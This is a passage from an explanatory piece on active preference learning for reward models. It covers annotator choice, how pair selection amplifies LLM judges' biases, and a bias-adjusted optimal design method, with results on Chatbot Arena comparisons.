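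None of this helps if the judge always gives the same answer for a given pair, because a second label would repeat the first. The developer would need a different judge or a person.

#### Choosing the annotator

Annotators also differ in how careful they are. When two responses are evenly matched, a label from someone who accidentally gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time carries a quarter as much information as one from someone who never does. It would then be worth paying up to four times as much per label for the careful annotator.

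A 2026 statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the textbook of the same name), describes methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison. Some send each question to the person whose expertise should help most. Another uses D-optimal design to pick the conversation and the annotator together. A developer with a few expensive experts and many cheaper annotators could use such methods to save the experts for the pairs that need them.

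### When selection exposes a judge's bias

Random mistakes cancel out over many labels. A language model's biases can cancel too, but only if the mix of pairs stays the same, and active selection deliberately changes it.

Suppose a judge favours longer responses by 10 percentage points when both responses are weak, and shorter ones by 10 points when both are strong. If half of all pairs are weak and half are strong, these biases cancel out. But if a rule like DTS selects strong pairs 80 per cent of the time, the labels favour shorter responses by 6 points on average, and the reward model learns to score shorter responses higher.

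*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* expresses this effect as a formula. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features, $\delta$ the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability, and $\omega$ how many times as often the rule selects a pair as random sampling would. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{active}}[\delta z] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[\delta z] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta z\big]$$

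The left side is the bias that reaches the reward model. The first term on the right may be zero if the judge is fair on average, but the second is nonzero whenever the rule favours pairs on which the judge errs in a particular direction. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a random sample of pairs won't reveal this second term.

Close pairs are the most vulnerable to a judge's errors. If a judge overrates B by half a point compared with A, it prefers B 55 per cent of the time, although most people would choose A. The same half-point error in favour of E lowers A's chance against E only from 98.2 to 97.1 per cent. Rules that select pairs with large gaps are also vulnerable, because their selector learns from the judge. If the judge favours long answers, the selector may start pairing the longest response with the shortest.

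#### Choosing pairs that separate quality from bias

The paper's remedy is *nuisance-adjusted optimal design* (NAOD). Statisticians call something a nuisance if they have to estimate it but don't care about it for its own sake, and here the nuisance is the judge's bias. The method models human preferences with Bradley-Terry scores and the judge's preferences with the same scores plus a bias term. It then asks how much a set of labels would show about the human scores once the bias has to be estimated as well:

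$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

$A$ is the information there would be about human preferences if the judge had no bias, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. With one preference feature and one bias feature, all three are single numbers. Suppose $A$ and $D$ are both 10. If length always rises in proportion to accuracy, $C$ is also 10 and the effective information is zero, because we can't tell from the labels whether the judge favors accuracy or length. If length varies independently of accuracy, $C$ is zero and all 10 units remain. If $C$ is 5, 7.5 units remain.

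NAOD selects pairs that keep this effective information high. It gives extra weight to scoring errors that would change what the trained model writes. A small set of human labels helps separate quality from bias.

The researchers tested the method on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used 17 language models as judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They applied the same bias correction after each selection rule in the table. "Proxy regret" here measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned scores departs from that implied by scores fitted to human labels. It is unrelated to the regret in dueling bandits.

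| Selection | Proxy regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Close calls (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| NAOD without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Adjusting for bias reduced proxy regret by 29.1 per cent compared with the same design without the adjustment. NAOD was 18.9 per cent better than D-optimal design. Choosing close calls to label was worse than collecting no new labels.

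The practical benefit looks much smaller. NAOD predicted human choices only about 0.1 percentage points more often than random selection, and the researchers didn't train a language model with any of the scores. NAOD's advantage over the unadjusted design also shrank as the number of judge labels grew.

The budgets above don't include the 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and judges, that NAOD used to learn the judges' biases. In a simulation, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted design when it had too few earlier comparisons, and did better only when there were about twice as many of them as new judge labels. A developer without such earlier comparisons might do better to spend the money on human labels for the pairs that matter most.

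### What happens when people give the labels?

Most experiments on selection rules used labels from simulators or language models. The best evidence with human labels comes from replays, in which researchers reveal existing labels only for the pairs a rule selects. Melo and colleagues ran their tests on summaries this way, and Zhao and Jun also used real preference data.

Replays include real human disagreement, but the rule can choose only from pairs that people have already labeled, so DRTS has no pool of 30 responses to search for the best and worst. A replay also can't show how annotators would react to the selected pairs. People probably take longer to decide between A and B than between A and E, and they may become careless after an hour of near-ties. If so, a close pair costs more than an easy one when the developer pays by the hour, and its label is less reliable than Bradley-Terry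 predicts.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports gains from active selection, but when the labels came from crowd workers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The workers were judging simulated control tasks, so the result may not carry over to text. Still, it is a reason to run a small trial with real annotators before relying on savings measured with a simulator.
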